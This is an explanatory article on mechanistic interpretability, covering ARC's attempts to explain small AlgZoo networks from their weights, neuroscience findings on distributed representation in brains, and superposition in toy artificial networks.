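For ARC, explaining a network means producing a mechanistic estimate, a prediction of its performance deduced from its weights without running it on samples. An estimate can be crude. Someone who knows only that a network chooses among ten answers might estimate its accuracy at 10 per cent.

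One way to judge an estimate is to compare its error with the error of random sampling for the same amount of computing. ARC conjectures that some mechanistic method can always do at least as well as sampling, if it has suitable advice about the network.

The other is surprise accounting, which measures in bits how unlikely an event is. A result with a 1 in 2 chance carries 1 bit of surprise, and one with a 1 in 2ⁿ chance carries n bits. If someone expects a network to guess, 1,000 correct answers to yes-or-no questions carry 1,000 bits. An explanation can reduce this surprise, but it may rely on other coincidences, such as two weights being almost equal. The total is the surprise of those coincidences plus any surprise that remains about the network's accuracy, given the explanation.

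Because training selects the weights, some coincidences are unsurprising. If training has in effect picked the best of 2⁴⁰ possible settings, we should expect a coincidence of 40 bits. ARC therefore says that someone fully understands a network when the total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of selection in its training.

In 2024, Jason Gross and colleagues proposed a related test, which is to write a short mathematical proof that a network's accuracy is at least a given figure. Anyone can prove this by running the network on every possible input, but that proof is enormous. Knowing the mechanism can shorten it to a few lines, as with the network with 100 switches. They tried about 100 ways of building such proofs for small transformers trained to find the largest of several numbers. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful explanations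 gave better guarantees.

Small unexplained errors were the main obstacle. Suppose an explanation leaves out 1,000 terms that are each at most 0.01 in size. A proof has to allow for all of them having the same sign, for a total error of 10. If they are unrelated, the total will usually be about 0.3. A mechanistic estimate can treat the terms as unrelated unless there is a reason not to, so it is a less strict test than a proof.

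### A network with ten weights

The family of AlgZoo networks that ARC has studied most reads a list of numbers one at a time and reports the position of the second largest. The smallest member reads two numbers, x₀ and x₁, so the second largest is just the smaller one. It has two units and ten weights. After analysing it, ARC built a perfect version by hand. That version first sets

- p = max(0, x₀)
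- q = max(0, −x₀)

and after reading the second number it computes

- p′ = max(0, x₁ − p + q) = max(0, x₁ − x₀)
- q′ = max(0, −x₁ + p − q) = max(0, x₀ − x₁)

The score for the first position is p′ − q′, or x₁ − x₀, and the score for the second is the negative of that. The network therefore picks the position of the smaller number. The comparing network for two switches does the same two subtractions.

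The trained version has the same pattern of positive and negative weights, but their sizes are less tidy. Its score for the second position minus its score for the first is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, which should be positive exactly when x₀ is larger. Both a₀ and a₁ are always positive, and their values depend on which of six regions of the plane contains the point (x₀, x₁). In four regions, knowing which of a₀ and a₁ is larger is enough to prove that the answer is always right. Mistakes are possible only in the other two, where a₀ and a₁ agree to about 1 part in 2,048.

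The error rate follows from geometry. In each of these two regions, the network's dividing line tilts away from the true line, x₀ = x₁, by about 1/4,096 of a radian, so the two wedges between the lines together cover about 1/2,048 of a radian. The test inputs are spread evenly over all directions, a full circle of 2π radians, so the network should be wrong on about one input in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. Getting a comparable answer by sampling would require running the network tens of thousands of times.

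ARC then counts the surprise in each step:

| Fact checked about the weights | Bits of surprise |
|---|---|
| The signs of all 10 weights | 10 |
| Whether each of the 4 weights between units is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 4 |
| Which of a₀ and a₁ is larger in each of four regions | 4 |
| Agreement to 1 part in 2,048 in each of two regions | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

ARC thinks training plausibly involved about 40 bits of selection, since training probably had to make a₀ and a₁ nearly equal. ARC is therefore fairly comfortable saying it fully understands the network. Nobody has measured the amount of selection directly, so this conclusion is partly a judgement, even for a network with ten weights.

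### From 32 weights to 432

The same approach quickly becomes impractical for longer lists, because the number of regions grows exponentially with the length of the list. The next network that ARC describes has four units and 32 weights, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5 per cent of the time. It has approximate symmetries, so one calculation can stand in for several regions, and ARC used these to roughly match the efficiency of sampling. ARC believes it more or less fully understands this network, though it is less sure than with the smallest one. The analysis also led to a handmade version that is right 99.99 per cent of the time.

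The method failed on a network with 16 units and 432 weights, which reads ten numbers and is 95.3 per cent accurate. ARC could work out roughly what five of the units do. One holds the largest number before the latest one, and another holds how much the latest number raised that maximum. The other three compare the latest number with a maximum, which in two cases excludes one particular earlier number.

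For this task, it is useful to leave out one number at a time and find the maximum of the rest. In the list 3, 7, 5, leaving out 3 or 5 doesn't change the maximum, but leaving out 7 lowers it to 5, the second-largest number. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that is right 99 per cent of the time.

But the handmade network has 22 units and the trained one has only 16, and ARC could not match most of the trained units to handmade ones. Most of the 11 remaining units have many strong connections, and the approximations used to explain the first five become less accurate for more complicated units. ARC found some parts it could interpret but could not combine them into an estimate of the network's accuracy.

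Sampling is hard to beat here. Running the network on 10,000 random lists takes about 29 million multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in a fraction of a second. This typically gives the accuracy to within 0.2 percentage points. A better mechanistic method would have to be at least as accurate with no more computing. ARC says it would regard this as a major research breakthrough for most of its larger models.

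### Later attempts

Several readers of ARC's post took up the challenge. One found that four of the units closely follow a formula based on the largest number so far, the second largest, and how long ago the largest appeared. Another found that removing almost any unit greatly reduced the network's accuracy. The same reader found that the combined activity of the units traces a spiral as the network reads the list, with different directions along the spiral corresponding to different positions in the list. A smaller correction helps distinguish lists where the largest number came before the second largest from lists where it came after.

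This looks like a distributed code with a regular shape, which is not quite what one would expect from either view. However, much of the analysis relied on patterns observed while running the network. Jacob Hilton, ARC's vice-president of research, asked whether one of the readers could turn the argument into an estimate of accuracy. He thought this reader was getting close, but said the account would have to deduce the patterns from the weights.

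About six months after the release, Hilton called progress on the challenge "fairly marginal". He knew of no work on these models apart from the comments on the post, so they remained unsolved partly because they had received little attention. His assessment also left out ARC's other research, which might eventually help. In *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, a talk on 31 August 2026, Hilton still described the models as uninterpreted.

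ARC has turned to networks with random weights. It hopes to find good methods for estimating what these networks do, then adapt those methods to each step of training. Some simple averages can be calculated without sampling. If z is a random number from a standard bell curve, for example, the average of max(0, z) is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. But each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs, and after a few layers they no longer follow a bell curve. ARC says its methods beat sampling on very wide networks but break down as the number of layers grows.

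In 2026 ARC and the competition company AIcrowd set up a contest to improve these methods. Contestants submit a program that receives the weights of a random network and estimates its average output using limited computation. The networks had eight middle layers of 256 units in the warm-up round and 32 middle layers in the next, which offered $50,000 in prizes. According to Hilton, the best warm-up programs seemed to combine one of ARC's methods with trained networks that improved its estimates. Such programs may win prizes, but the trained networks in them would also need to be explained.

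According to Hilton, the contest excludes trained networks because contestants could use a great deal of computing in advance to learn the statistical relation between weights and outputs. Methods based on understanding would have trouble competing with that. So even a decisive win would leave open whether anyone can explain the network with 432 weights.

### A demanding definition or a real barrier

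One could argue that ARC failed because its standard is unreasonable. A programmer who writes 50 rules for catching junk mail can explain every rule but still has to run the program on real mail to find out how often it makes mistakes. By ARC's definition, the programmer doesn't fully understand the program, which isn't how most people use the word "understand". ARC itself says its approach is ambitious and mechanistic but perhaps isn't interpretability.

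The excuse is weaker for AlgZoo than for junk mail, because the inputs to ARC's networks are plain random numbers, whereas real mail is complicated in ways that have nothing to do with the program. Some ordinary programs also pass the test easily. Someone who knows that the Jane Street network computes a 128-bit hash can estimate that a random text has about 1 chance in 2¹²⁸ of producing a 1, which no feasible amount of sampling could show. Estimates of rare events are especially useful for safety, because a dangerous failure may never appear in a sample.

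The result could be an early sign of a real barrier. A language model can easily find the second-largest number in a list, so a full explanation of the model would presumably have to cover that ability and many others. If researchers can't fully explain a network with 432 weights, they seem unlikely to fully explain one with billions.

The number of weights is a bad guide to difficulty, however. Researchers understand the main mechanism of the network that adds with a modulus of 113 far better than that of ARC's network, even though the addition network has more than 200,000 weights. It has many units for each frequency, and mathematicians had already worked out the relevant theory. ARC's network has to do its task with fewer units than the tidy handmade solution needs. McCracken and colleagues found that the units in wider addition networks followed cleaner waves, so a larger network for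 finding the second-largest number might also be easier to understand. Language models have far more units but also far more to store, so it isn't clear whether they are more like the addition network or ARC's.

The two networks also faced different tests. Nanda and colleagues checked their explanation by running the altered network rather than deducing its accuracy from the weights alone. The success with addition supports the claim that training can produce an algorithm that researchers can recover, but it does not show that anyone can account for everything such a network does, including its mistakes.

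*Returning to ARC*, a 2026 essay by ARC's returning executive director, distinguishes whether explanations exist from whether people can find them. He thinks it very likely that everything a network does has a good explanation, since mathematicians and physicists have nearly always explained surprising results eventually. He sees a less than even chance that finding such explanations takes little more effort than training the networks did, and gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. If the approach fails, he thinks there is a significant chance that ARC will know within 6 to 12 months.

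## What neuroscience found about distributed representation in brains

ARC could not find a clear function for most of the units in its network with 432 weights. Neuroscientists have argued about similar cells in the brain for more than fifty years. A neuron, or nerve cell, sends brief electrical pulses called spikes to other neurons, mostly across junctions called synapses. Its rate of spiking corresponds roughly to a unit's activation, and the strength of a synapse to a weight. Supporters of the brain view base their picture of trained networks on research on neurons, but that research only partly supports it.

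### One cell or many

In 1972 the British neuroscientist Horace Barlow proposed a "neuron doctrine" for perception. Researchers had found single cells in the visual system that respond to particular things, such as an edge at one angle. Barlow thought that cells further along the visual pathway respond to more complex and meaningful things, so only a small fraction of them need to be active to represent a scene. The extreme version of this idea is the grandmother cell, a single neuron that fires only when you see your grandmother. The name began as a joke in lectures by the MIT neuroscientist Jerome Lettvin. Barlow's own view was less extreme, since he expected each scene to activate many cells in combination.

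A brain made of grandmother cells would be easy to read, because each cell would be like a well-named variable in a program. But it would use its cells inefficiently. A hundred grandmother cells can represent only 100 things, but if each thing activates a different set of five cells, the same hundred can represent more than 75 million. Losing a single grandmother cell could also erase the memory of a person.

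In 1986, Apostolos Georgopoulos and colleagues published the classic example of a population code, in which many cells jointly represent something. They recorded from the motor cortex, a region that helps control movement, while monkeys reached in different directions. Each cell fired fastest for one preferred direction, and its rate fell with the cosine of the angle between that direction and the reach. One cell's rate therefore can't identify the reach, because reaches at equal angles on either side of its preferred direction produce the same rate. To recover the direction of the reach, the researchers drew an arrow for each cell along its preferred direction, with a length equal to the change in its firing rate, and added up the arrows. The sum, called the population vector, pointed close to the actual direction of the reach.

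Suppose four cells prefer right, up, left and down, and the monkey reaches at 30° above right. Their firing rates change by 0.87, 0.5, −0.87 and −0.5. A negative change reverses a cell's arrow, so the right and left cells together contribute 1.73 to the right, and the up and down cells contribute 1 upwards. The sum points at 30°. If the cell that prefers right dies, the sum shifts to 49°. With 200 cells whose preferred directions are evenly spaced, losing any one moves the sum by less than a third of a degree.

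One line of mathematics describes this code even though it is thoroughly distributed, so spreading information over many cells does not by itself make a system hard to explain. But the fact that investigators can calculate a population vector does not show that any later part of the brain does the same. Hu and colleagues give an example from human vision, where researchers can read the category of a picture from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise it.

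In 2005 Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues found cells that looked much like grandmother cells. They recorded from people with epilepsy, whose doctors had implanted electrodes to locate the source of their seizures. One neuron responded to several photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston and hardly at all to pictures of other people. Another responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, and her written name.

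Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not conclude that a single cell represents each person. If only one neuron in a billion represented an actress, a team that sampled 1,000 neurons would have about one chance in a million of finding it. They had also shown each patient only a small selection of the things the patient could recognise. Suppose every cell responds to 0.5 per cent of 20,000 familiar people and objects, or 100 of them. In a test with 100 pictures, about 61 per cent of the cells would respond to none, and about three quarters of the rest would respond to exactly one, so most cells that responded would seem to represent one thing even though each responds to 100. The Aniston neuron later also responded to Lisa Kudrow, who appeared with Aniston in a television series.

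These cells are probably part of a sparse distributed code, in which each item activates a small share of the cells and each cell helps represent several items. Such a code is much easier to decode than one in which each item activates half the cells, but a researcher who names a cell after the first picture that activates it will often be wrong.

### Cells that respond to mixtures

Many cells in the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning and following rules, have mixed selectivity, meaning that they respond to combinations of things, such as a particular picture during a particular task. *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (Rigotti, Barak and colleagues, 2013) analysed recordings from monkeys that had to remember two pictures in order. After a short delay, the monkeys either looked at the two pictures in the right order or judged whether a second pair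 matched the first, depending on the task. Single cells' responses depended on combinations of the task, the pictures and their order, and seemed disordered.

Rigotti and colleagues showed that mixing can be useful. Suppose a monkey sees a picture and must press a lever if it shows a cat under rule one, or if it shows anything else under rule two. Let x₁ be 1 when the picture shows a cat and x₂ be 1 when rule two applies. The monkey should press when exactly one of x₁ and x₂ is 1. This is the same problem as the two switches.

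Imagine first that the brain has only purely selective cells, one for x₁ and one for x₂. A later cell, called a linear readout, adds its weighted inputs and fires if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ exceeds a threshold t. It needs

- w₁ > t and w₂ > t, to fire for each input alone
- t ≥ 0, to stay silent when both inputs are 0
- w₁ + w₂ ≤ t, to stay silent when both are 1

The first line implies that w₁ + w₂ is greater than 2t, and since t is not negative, that is at least t. This contradicts the last line, so no choice of weights works. Adding one cell m that fires only for the combination solves the problem:

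| Cat (x₁) | Rule two (x₂) | Both (m) | x₁ + x₂ − 2m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A threshold of one half now gives the right answer every time. The mixing has to be nonlinear for the same reason that the middle units have to be nonlinear in the networks for two switches.

Mixing becomes more valuable as tasks get more complicated. With two on/off variables, a linear readout of purely selective cells can implement 14 of the 16 possible yes-or-no rules, but with four variables it can implement only 1,882 of 65,536. If the population also has enough suitably mixed cells, a linear readout can implement any of these rules, and the animal can learn a new one by changing only the readout's weights.

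Rigotti and colleagues also found that they could still read each aspect of the task from the population after removing individual cells' selectivity for it. For example, cell P might fire for a cat, and cell Q when exactly one of x₁ and x₂ is 1. Neither cell fires more under one rule than the other when averaged over the pictures. But when P is silent, rule two applies if Q fires, and rule one applies if Q is silent too. Testing each cell separately for a preference between the rules would miss this information.

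When the monkeys made mistakes, the activity patterns filled fewer independent dimensions than when they answered correctly. One would expect this if the monkeys relied on the mixtures, but the correlation could have another cause, such as inattention.

Later recordings suggest that mixing only partly explains how the brain represents information. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal* (2022) reports only limited nonlinear selectivity in two areas involved in cognitive tasks. In *Sequential neuronal processing of number values, abstract decision, and action* (2024), researchers recorded from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that judged whether two numbers were the same. They found some cells that responded only to a number or only to the decision, alongside mixed ones. The population first carried rich information about the numbers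 and their order, then represented the decision in a few dimensions that did not depend on which numbers the monkey had seen. The same pattern held for pairs the monkey had never seen, which would not be expected if the code treated every combination separately.

The mixing also seems to have some order. If cells received random connections from purely selective ones, mixtures would appear automatically, and chance would be the only explanation for any given cell's mixture. Lindsay, Rigotti and colleagues (2014), in *Hebbian-inspired rewiring of a random network replicates pattern of selectivity*, found that random wiring explained only part of the mixing in data from monkeys. A random network came closer to the data when it was rewired on the Hebbian principle that learning strengthens connections between cells that are active together.

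Many prefrontal cells have no fixed meaning that a person could state in a word, which gives some support to the view that neural networks are more like brains. However, cell m has an exact meaning and a clear effect on the readout. Because of mixed selectivity, we can't list one meaning for each cell, but the population could still be running a definite algorithm whose variables are spread across many cells.

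### Circuits and population states

David Barack, a philosopher, and John Krakauer, a neuroscientist, argued in 2021 that researchers hold two ideas of what counts as an explanation. They named one after Charles Sherrington, who explained reflexes by tracing connections between nerve cells. A Sherringtonian explanation describes which cells do what and how they pass signals to each other. They named the other after John Hopfield, a physicist who described memories as stable states of a whole network. A Hopfieldian explanation treats the activity of a population of cells as a point in a space with one dimension per cell, and describes how that point moves.

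"Two Views on the Cognitive Brain" illustrates the difference between the Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian accounts with monkeys that watch a cloud of moving dots and look left or right to report which way most of them drift. In the Sherringtonian account, neurons in one visual area detect motion and send signals to neurons in another area, whose activity rises as evidence accumulates and triggers an eye movement when it reaches a threshold. In the Hopfieldian account, the state of the prefrontal cortex moves along one axis according to the strength of the motion and along another according to the choice. How much each cell contributes to each axis is secondary in this account.

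Barack and Krakauer think only the Hopfieldian approach can explain cognition. They grant that a single neuron could solve a problem like the one with the cat and the two rules, and that researchers have seen human neurons do something similar. But a brain that used a dedicated set of cells for every such combination would need an impractically large look-up table.

The connections between cells presumably explain why activity follows a particular path through a space of population states, which the path alone does not explain. In *Reconciling the dichotomy between Sherringtonian and Hopfieldian views on neural computations*, Lin, Ghosh and colleagues (2023) organised a debate on whether the two approaches can be combined, with Barack and Krakauer among the speakers. They attributed the Hopfieldian approach partly to devices that record many cells at once, and partly to the failure of single-cell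 activity to explain many cognitive phenomena.

The Hopfieldian approach differs from the brain view, although both play down individual cells. An axis for the strength of motion is a variable spread over many cells, much like the directions that Olah treats as variables in a trained network. A supporter of the program view could accept the whole Hopfieldian account of the dots and still ask which algorithm updates the variables.

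### The worm with a complete wiring map

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons. In 1986 John White and colleagues published a map of its connections, traced from electron microscope images of thin slices. Researchers spent decades trying to fill the map's large gaps, particularly in the nerve cord along the worm's belly. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2011) suggests that such a map is probably necessary for understanding a nervous system but may not be sufficient.

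The map has helped researchers explain particular behaviours. For example, they know which cells make a worm back away from a touch on the head and which are active when it turns. Using the map to predict how activity spreads through the whole network is a harder test.

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) carried out this test in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*. They engineered worms whose neurons become active under a focused beam of light and glow in proportion to their activity. They then stimulated one neuron at a time, every 30 seconds, and recorded how the other neurons in the head responded. Across 113 worms, they measured 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head. Only 1,310 pairs, or 6 per cent, met a strict criterion for a reliable response.

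Pairs of neurons with a direct synapse were more likely than others to show a response when one cell was stimulated. But for many directly wired pairs, the data reliably showed that stimulating one cell did not affect the other. Signals can also travel indirectly, so Randi and colleagues simulated the whole network, taking the strengths of connections from the map and estimating from gene activity whether each one excites or inhibits. The simulation predicted the measured responses less accurately than guessing the average every time.

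Unknown strengths and signs were part of the problem. One synaptic connection has the molecular equipment to inhibit its target, but its overall effect is to excite it. When the researchers chose the strengths and signs that best fitted their measurements, using only connections on the map, agreement improved but was still poor.

Neurons can also send signals outside the wiring by releasing small proteins called neuropeptides, which drift through the surrounding fluid to any cell with a suitable receptor. A neuron called RID has few outgoing synapses, and the simulation predicted that three other types of neuron would not respond to it, but all three responded strongly. In mutant worms that release far fewer neuropeptides, these responses shrank or disappeared. Randi and colleagues found 53 pairs of neurons in which one responded to the other in ordinary worms but not in the mutants, and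 they think at least that many pairs communicate only through neuropeptides. The mutants' responses matched the wiring map better, but still not well, so neuropeptide signals explain only part of the mismatch.

The measured responses were better than the wiring map at predicting which neurons would be active together without stimulation. The experiment had limits, though. The researchers had immobilised the worms, and the genetic changes made them less active than normal worms. They stimulated neurons one at a time, so they could not see effects that appear only when two are active together. The response of the same pair also varied from trial to trial in size, timing and sometimes sign.

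Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues (2023) have since mapped the possible neuropeptide signals between the worm's cells in *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*. A more recent paper, *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, simulates a core group of neurons that help the worm switch between moving forwards and backwards, and compares their responses with those Randi and colleagues measured. Without a stimulus, the simulated network settles into a state that favours forward movement. Nearly forty years after the first map of the worm's nervous system, the model covers a small part of it.

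### The fly

In 2024 a collaboration called FlyWire published the wiring of a whole adult fruit fly brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Philip Shiu and colleagues used a version of the map to build a simple simulation in which each neuron adds up its inputs and fires when the total passes a threshold. The number of synapses sets the strength of a connection, and the chemical that the sending neuron is predicted to release determines whether the connection excites or inhibits the receiving neuron.

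When Shiu and colleagues activated the simulated neurons that taste sugar, the model correctly predicted which other neurons respond to taste and which the fly needs to start feeding. It also identified a small set of neurons that make a fly groom its antennae. The team confirmed several predictions by activating neurons in real flies. The model leaves out neuropeptides and ignores differences between cell types, so the evidence from the worm gave some reason to expect it to fail.

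However, Shiu and colleagues mostly asked which cells take part in a behaviour that runs from particular sense organs to particular muscles, while Randi and colleagues asked how strongly every measured cell affects every other. A wiring map may be good enough to trace the main pathways but still poorly predict how strongly the cells along them affect each other.

Knowing what a circuit is for can make up for some of the properties that a wiring map leaves out. In 2024, Janne Lappalainen and colleagues built a model from the wiring of 64 cell types in the fly's visual system, then trained the unknown properties of its cells and synapses until it could detect motion. Its predictions agreed with recordings from 26 earlier studies. In 2025, other teams released maps of both the fly's brain and its nerve cord, so researchers can now follow connections from the brain to the cells that drive the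 legs and wings. These maps do not record how active the cells are.

### One rhythm from many circuits

Even a perfect account of one animal may not apply to the next. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) studied this problem in a small circuit that moves part of a lobster's stomach. Its neurons fire in three bursts, always in the same order. The researchers simulated a simplified version with three model neurons and seven synapses. Each neuron had five or six variants, and each synapse had five or six possible strengths, ranging from no effect to strong enough to take over the receiving cell. They ran all 20,250,000 combinations.

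| Result of the simulation | Number of circuits | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Bursts in the right order | 4,047,375 | 20% |
| Also within the range of real lobsters on 15 measures of timing | 452,516 | 2.2% |

The lobster ranges came from recordings of 99 animals. Circuits that passed the stricter test could differ greatly. Two circuits with almost the same rhythm differed by at least a factor of three in every strength compared. All 150 combinations of model neurons could produce a realistic rhythm, and six of the seven synapses could take any strength in the tested range. When structurally different arrangements produce the same function, biologists call it degeneracy.

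The details still matter in a degenerate system, since nearly 98 per cent of the circuits failed the stricter test. Usually the values have to fit together. Suppose a circuit works only if two strengths multiply to 12. One animal might have strengths of 2 and 6, and another 6 and 2. A researcher who averages the two animals gets 4 and 4, which multiply to 16, and so describes a circuit that doesn't work.

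Prinz and colleagues found two simple rules. One synapse, from the second neuron in the sequence to the third, was almost always weak in the realistic circuits, and it is weak in real lobsters too. The first neuron largely set the speed of the rhythm. But for many of the circuits that failed, the researchers knew every number in the list of properties and still had no obvious explanation. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, a later study in eLife, compares 100 versions of the circuit with similar rhythms. The rhythm tolerated changes to the synapses better than changes to the neurons themselves.

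The lobster results concern differences between circuits, though they are sometimes taken as evidence for the brain view. Each simulated circuit still has one mechanism, just as the clock and pizza networks each add numbers in a definite way. Degeneracy would limit understanding in a different way, because if every individual arrives at its own arrangement, researchers must either study each one separately or settle for rules that hold across all of them.

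### When silencing and removal disagree

Neuroscientists often infer what a brain area does by disabling it, either silencing it for an hour with a drug or destroying it permanently. *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015) found that the two methods can give opposite answers.

An adult male zebra finch sings one learned song, which hardly changes from day to day. A brain area called Nif sends signals to another called HVC, which is thought to control the song's timing. When Otchy and colleagues silenced Nif with a drug in five birds, the songs lost their normal structure within minutes and resembled the babbling of young birds just starting to learn. When they destroyed Nif in five other birds, the songs were close to normal when the birds first sang again, two days later.

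They saw the same contradiction in rats that had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. One rat lost most of its skill when they silenced part of its motor cortex. They later destroyed the same rat's motor cortex, and ten days after that it performed as well as before. Neither the rat nor the birds had practised in the meantime, so relearning could not explain the recovery.

The researchers destroyed Nif on one side of the brain while recording from HVC, and analysed the four birds in which most of Nif was gone. Activity in HVC dropped sharply, then recovered over several hours. The first songs after the damage were often distorted, and the patterns of activity in HVC were very different from before. By the second day, the song was normal again and the earlier patterns had largely returned.

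Otchy and colleagues explain this by proposing that HVC cells adjust to keep their activity near a set level. For example, a cell might fire when its input reaches 10, and normally receive 8 from its neighbours in HVC and 4 from Nif. Without Nif, its input drops to 8 and it falls silent, so the cells that depend on it fall silent too. If it then lowers its threshold to 7, it can fire again on its neighbours' input alone. In the researchers' simulation of HVC as a chain of such cells, the chain failed after losing the input from Nif and recovered once the cells adjusted.

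On this account, HVC needs steady input from Nif but does not get the song's pattern from it, so silencing Nif makes its role in song seem larger than it is.

Permanent damage can mislead in the other direction. *Methods matter* (2018) describes two brain structures that can each trigger rapid eye movements in monkeys. Destroying either one impairs these movements only temporarily, but destroying both causes a lasting impairment. A researcher who destroyed only one at a time might conclude that neither matters. In the monkeys, the remaining structure serves as a backup, whereas in the finches the remaining area resumed a function it already had.

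Researchers can distinguish such arrangements with careful experiments. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice that had to remember a planned movement for a few seconds. When researchers briefly silenced the relevant area on one side of the brain, its activity soon returned to the right pattern. When they silenced both sides, the activity did not return in time. They concluded that either side can hold the plan and restore the other side's activity. This kind of robustness is compatible with the view that neural networks are like programs.

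Two further experiments on finches fit this interpretation less well. In *The Song Must Go On* (2012), researchers cut completely through HVC on both sides of the brain in five birds. The song became slower and more variable for a day or so and then recovered, which would be surprising if HVC depended on a single chain of cells running from one end to the other. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, researchers permanently muted HVC's inhibitory cells, which reduce the activity of other cells. After ten days the song no longer resembled the original. It later recovered even though HVC's activity had only partly returned to normal, so a single bird can apparently produce much the same song from different patterns of activity.

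### Limits of measurement and limits of organisation

Some of these difficulties come from the limits of our instruments and don't apply to artificial networks. Researchers studying the worm don't know the strengths and signs of most connections, and their map of synapses leaves out the neuropeptides. Once measured, a neuropeptide signal is just another connection with a strength and a delay. In The Transmitter's *The limits of neuroscience*, Mark Humphries argues that some measurements may never be possible in a human brain. Recording and stimulating a large share of the neurons with light would require so many photons that they would scatter into noise and heat the tissue, changing the activity researchers wanted to see.

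Other difficulties would remain even with perfect instruments. A complete recording of the prefrontal cortex would still contain cells that respond to mixtures, and complete records of two lobsters might still show two different circuits. Prinz and colleagues had complete records of all 20 million of their model circuits. Standard methods also failed on a fully recorded video-game chip, which is another reason to doubt that access alone is enough.

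Recovery from damage belongs partly to each group. Brains reorganise during an experiment, and better recordings let researchers watch this happen, as they did in HVC. A trained network's weights normally stay fixed during testing, so it cannot slowly adjust its thresholds as a finch seems to. Any compensation has to come from parts that respond immediately to the changed activations.

Brain cells also have levels of detail inside them, unlike the units of an artificial network. In the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Will we ever understand the brain?* (2025), Botond Roska says that even after working out what circuits do cell by cell, researchers would have to go on to study each gene and protein.

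Most of the 12 neuroscientists interviewed doubt that anyone will ever fully understand the brain, though they differ on what full understanding means. Peter Dayan puts the chance of an account that specifies everything at essentially zero, because the brain is too complicated. He still hopes for models good enough to make predictions in psychiatry and to design treatments, and doesn't think most of them will need details of particular synapses. Arjun Bharioke would be satisfied with less than a complete account but more than current science can offer. He wants to be able to look at a group of neurons and their connections and correctly predict what one of them will do.

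## Distributed representation and redundancy in artificial networks

In artificial networks, researchers can test whether spreading a function over many units makes it impossible to decode or only means that single units are the wrong things to look at.

### Selective units and important units

Many early studies of image networks searched for units that respond to one kind of thing, such as cats. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested whether such units matter more than others. They measured how selective a unit is with the formula

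selectivity = (a − b) / (a + b)

where a is the unit's average activation for the class that excites it most, and b is its average for all the other classes. A unit that averages 9 for cats and 1 for everything else scores 0.8. They then set each unit to zero in turn and measured how much worse the network did.

In a small network that reads handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage caused by removing it was only 0.095, where 1 would be perfect agreement. In a network that classifies small photographs, the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage, mainly because of the early layers. In a much larger image network, removing selective units did no more harm than removing others.

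The counting network for two switches behaves the same way, so this behavior doesn't clearly support the brain view. Its unit h₁ is equally active on average whether the answer is 0 or 1, so its selectivity is 0. Its unit h₂ is active only when the answer is 0, so its selectivity is 1. Yet removing h₁ makes three of the four answers wrong, while removing h₂ makes only one wrong. Both units have exact meanings, though neither unit stands for one of the answers.

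Morcos and colleagues note that they tested selectivity for classes, not for simpler features. A unit that detects fur could matter a lot and still score low on class selectivity, because many animals have fur. Hu and colleagues also point to 2020 work by David Bau and colleagues, who found interpretable units that changed a network's behaviour when the researchers manipulated them. So the 2018 result mostly rules out the shortcut of finding a network's important parts by looking for its most selective units.

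The same experiments complicate the argument from robustness, because they suggest that tolerance of damage is a poor sign that a network is a collection of special cases. Removing units did more harm to networks that had memorised randomly shuffled labels than to networks trained on the true ones. Among 200 networks with the same design and training data, the five that did best on new pictures also withstood damage better than the five that did worst.

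### Five features in two dimensions

In 2020, Olah and colleagues suspected that networks use superposition to store more features than they have units. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues produced superposition in networks small enough to draw.

One of these networks has to squeeze five numbers into two and then recover the original five. Each number is a feature with a value between 0 and 1. The network gives each feature an arrow in a plane and adds up the arrows of the features that are present, which gives a point h. To recover feature i, it multiplies h by that feature's arrow wᵢ, which measures how far h lies in the arrow's direction. It then adds a fixed number b and replaces a negative result with zero:

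x′ᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · h + b)

A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions. When the five features were present all the time, the network kept the two most important and ignored the rest. When each was absent 80 per cent of the time, the network stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, in directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

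Neighbouring arrows in a pentagon are 72° apart, so each feature also produces a weak signal for its neighbours, which Elhage and colleagues call interference. Suppose the arrows have length 1.2, b is −0.45, and one feature is fully on.

| Feature | Angle from the active feature | wᵢ · h | After adding b | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The active one | 0° | 1.45 | 1.00 | 1 |
| Its two neighbours | 72° | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
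| The other two | 144° | −1.17 | −1.62 | 0 |

The max function removes the negative interference by itself, and the negative b acts as a threshold that removes the small positive interference. Without the max function, storing an extra feature this way would never be worth the interference it causes.

The scheme fails when certain pairs of features are present together. If we number the features 1 to 5 round the pentagon and switch on 1 and 3, each nearly cancels the other, and both add to the reading for feature 2, which lies between them. The network then outputs 0.45 for feature 2, which is absent, and zero for the others, including the two that are present. Superposition therefore suits rare features, which seldom coincide. If each feature is present 10 per cent of the time, two or more coincide on about 8 per cent of inputs, but if each is present 1 per cent of the time, this happens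 on only about one input in 1,000.

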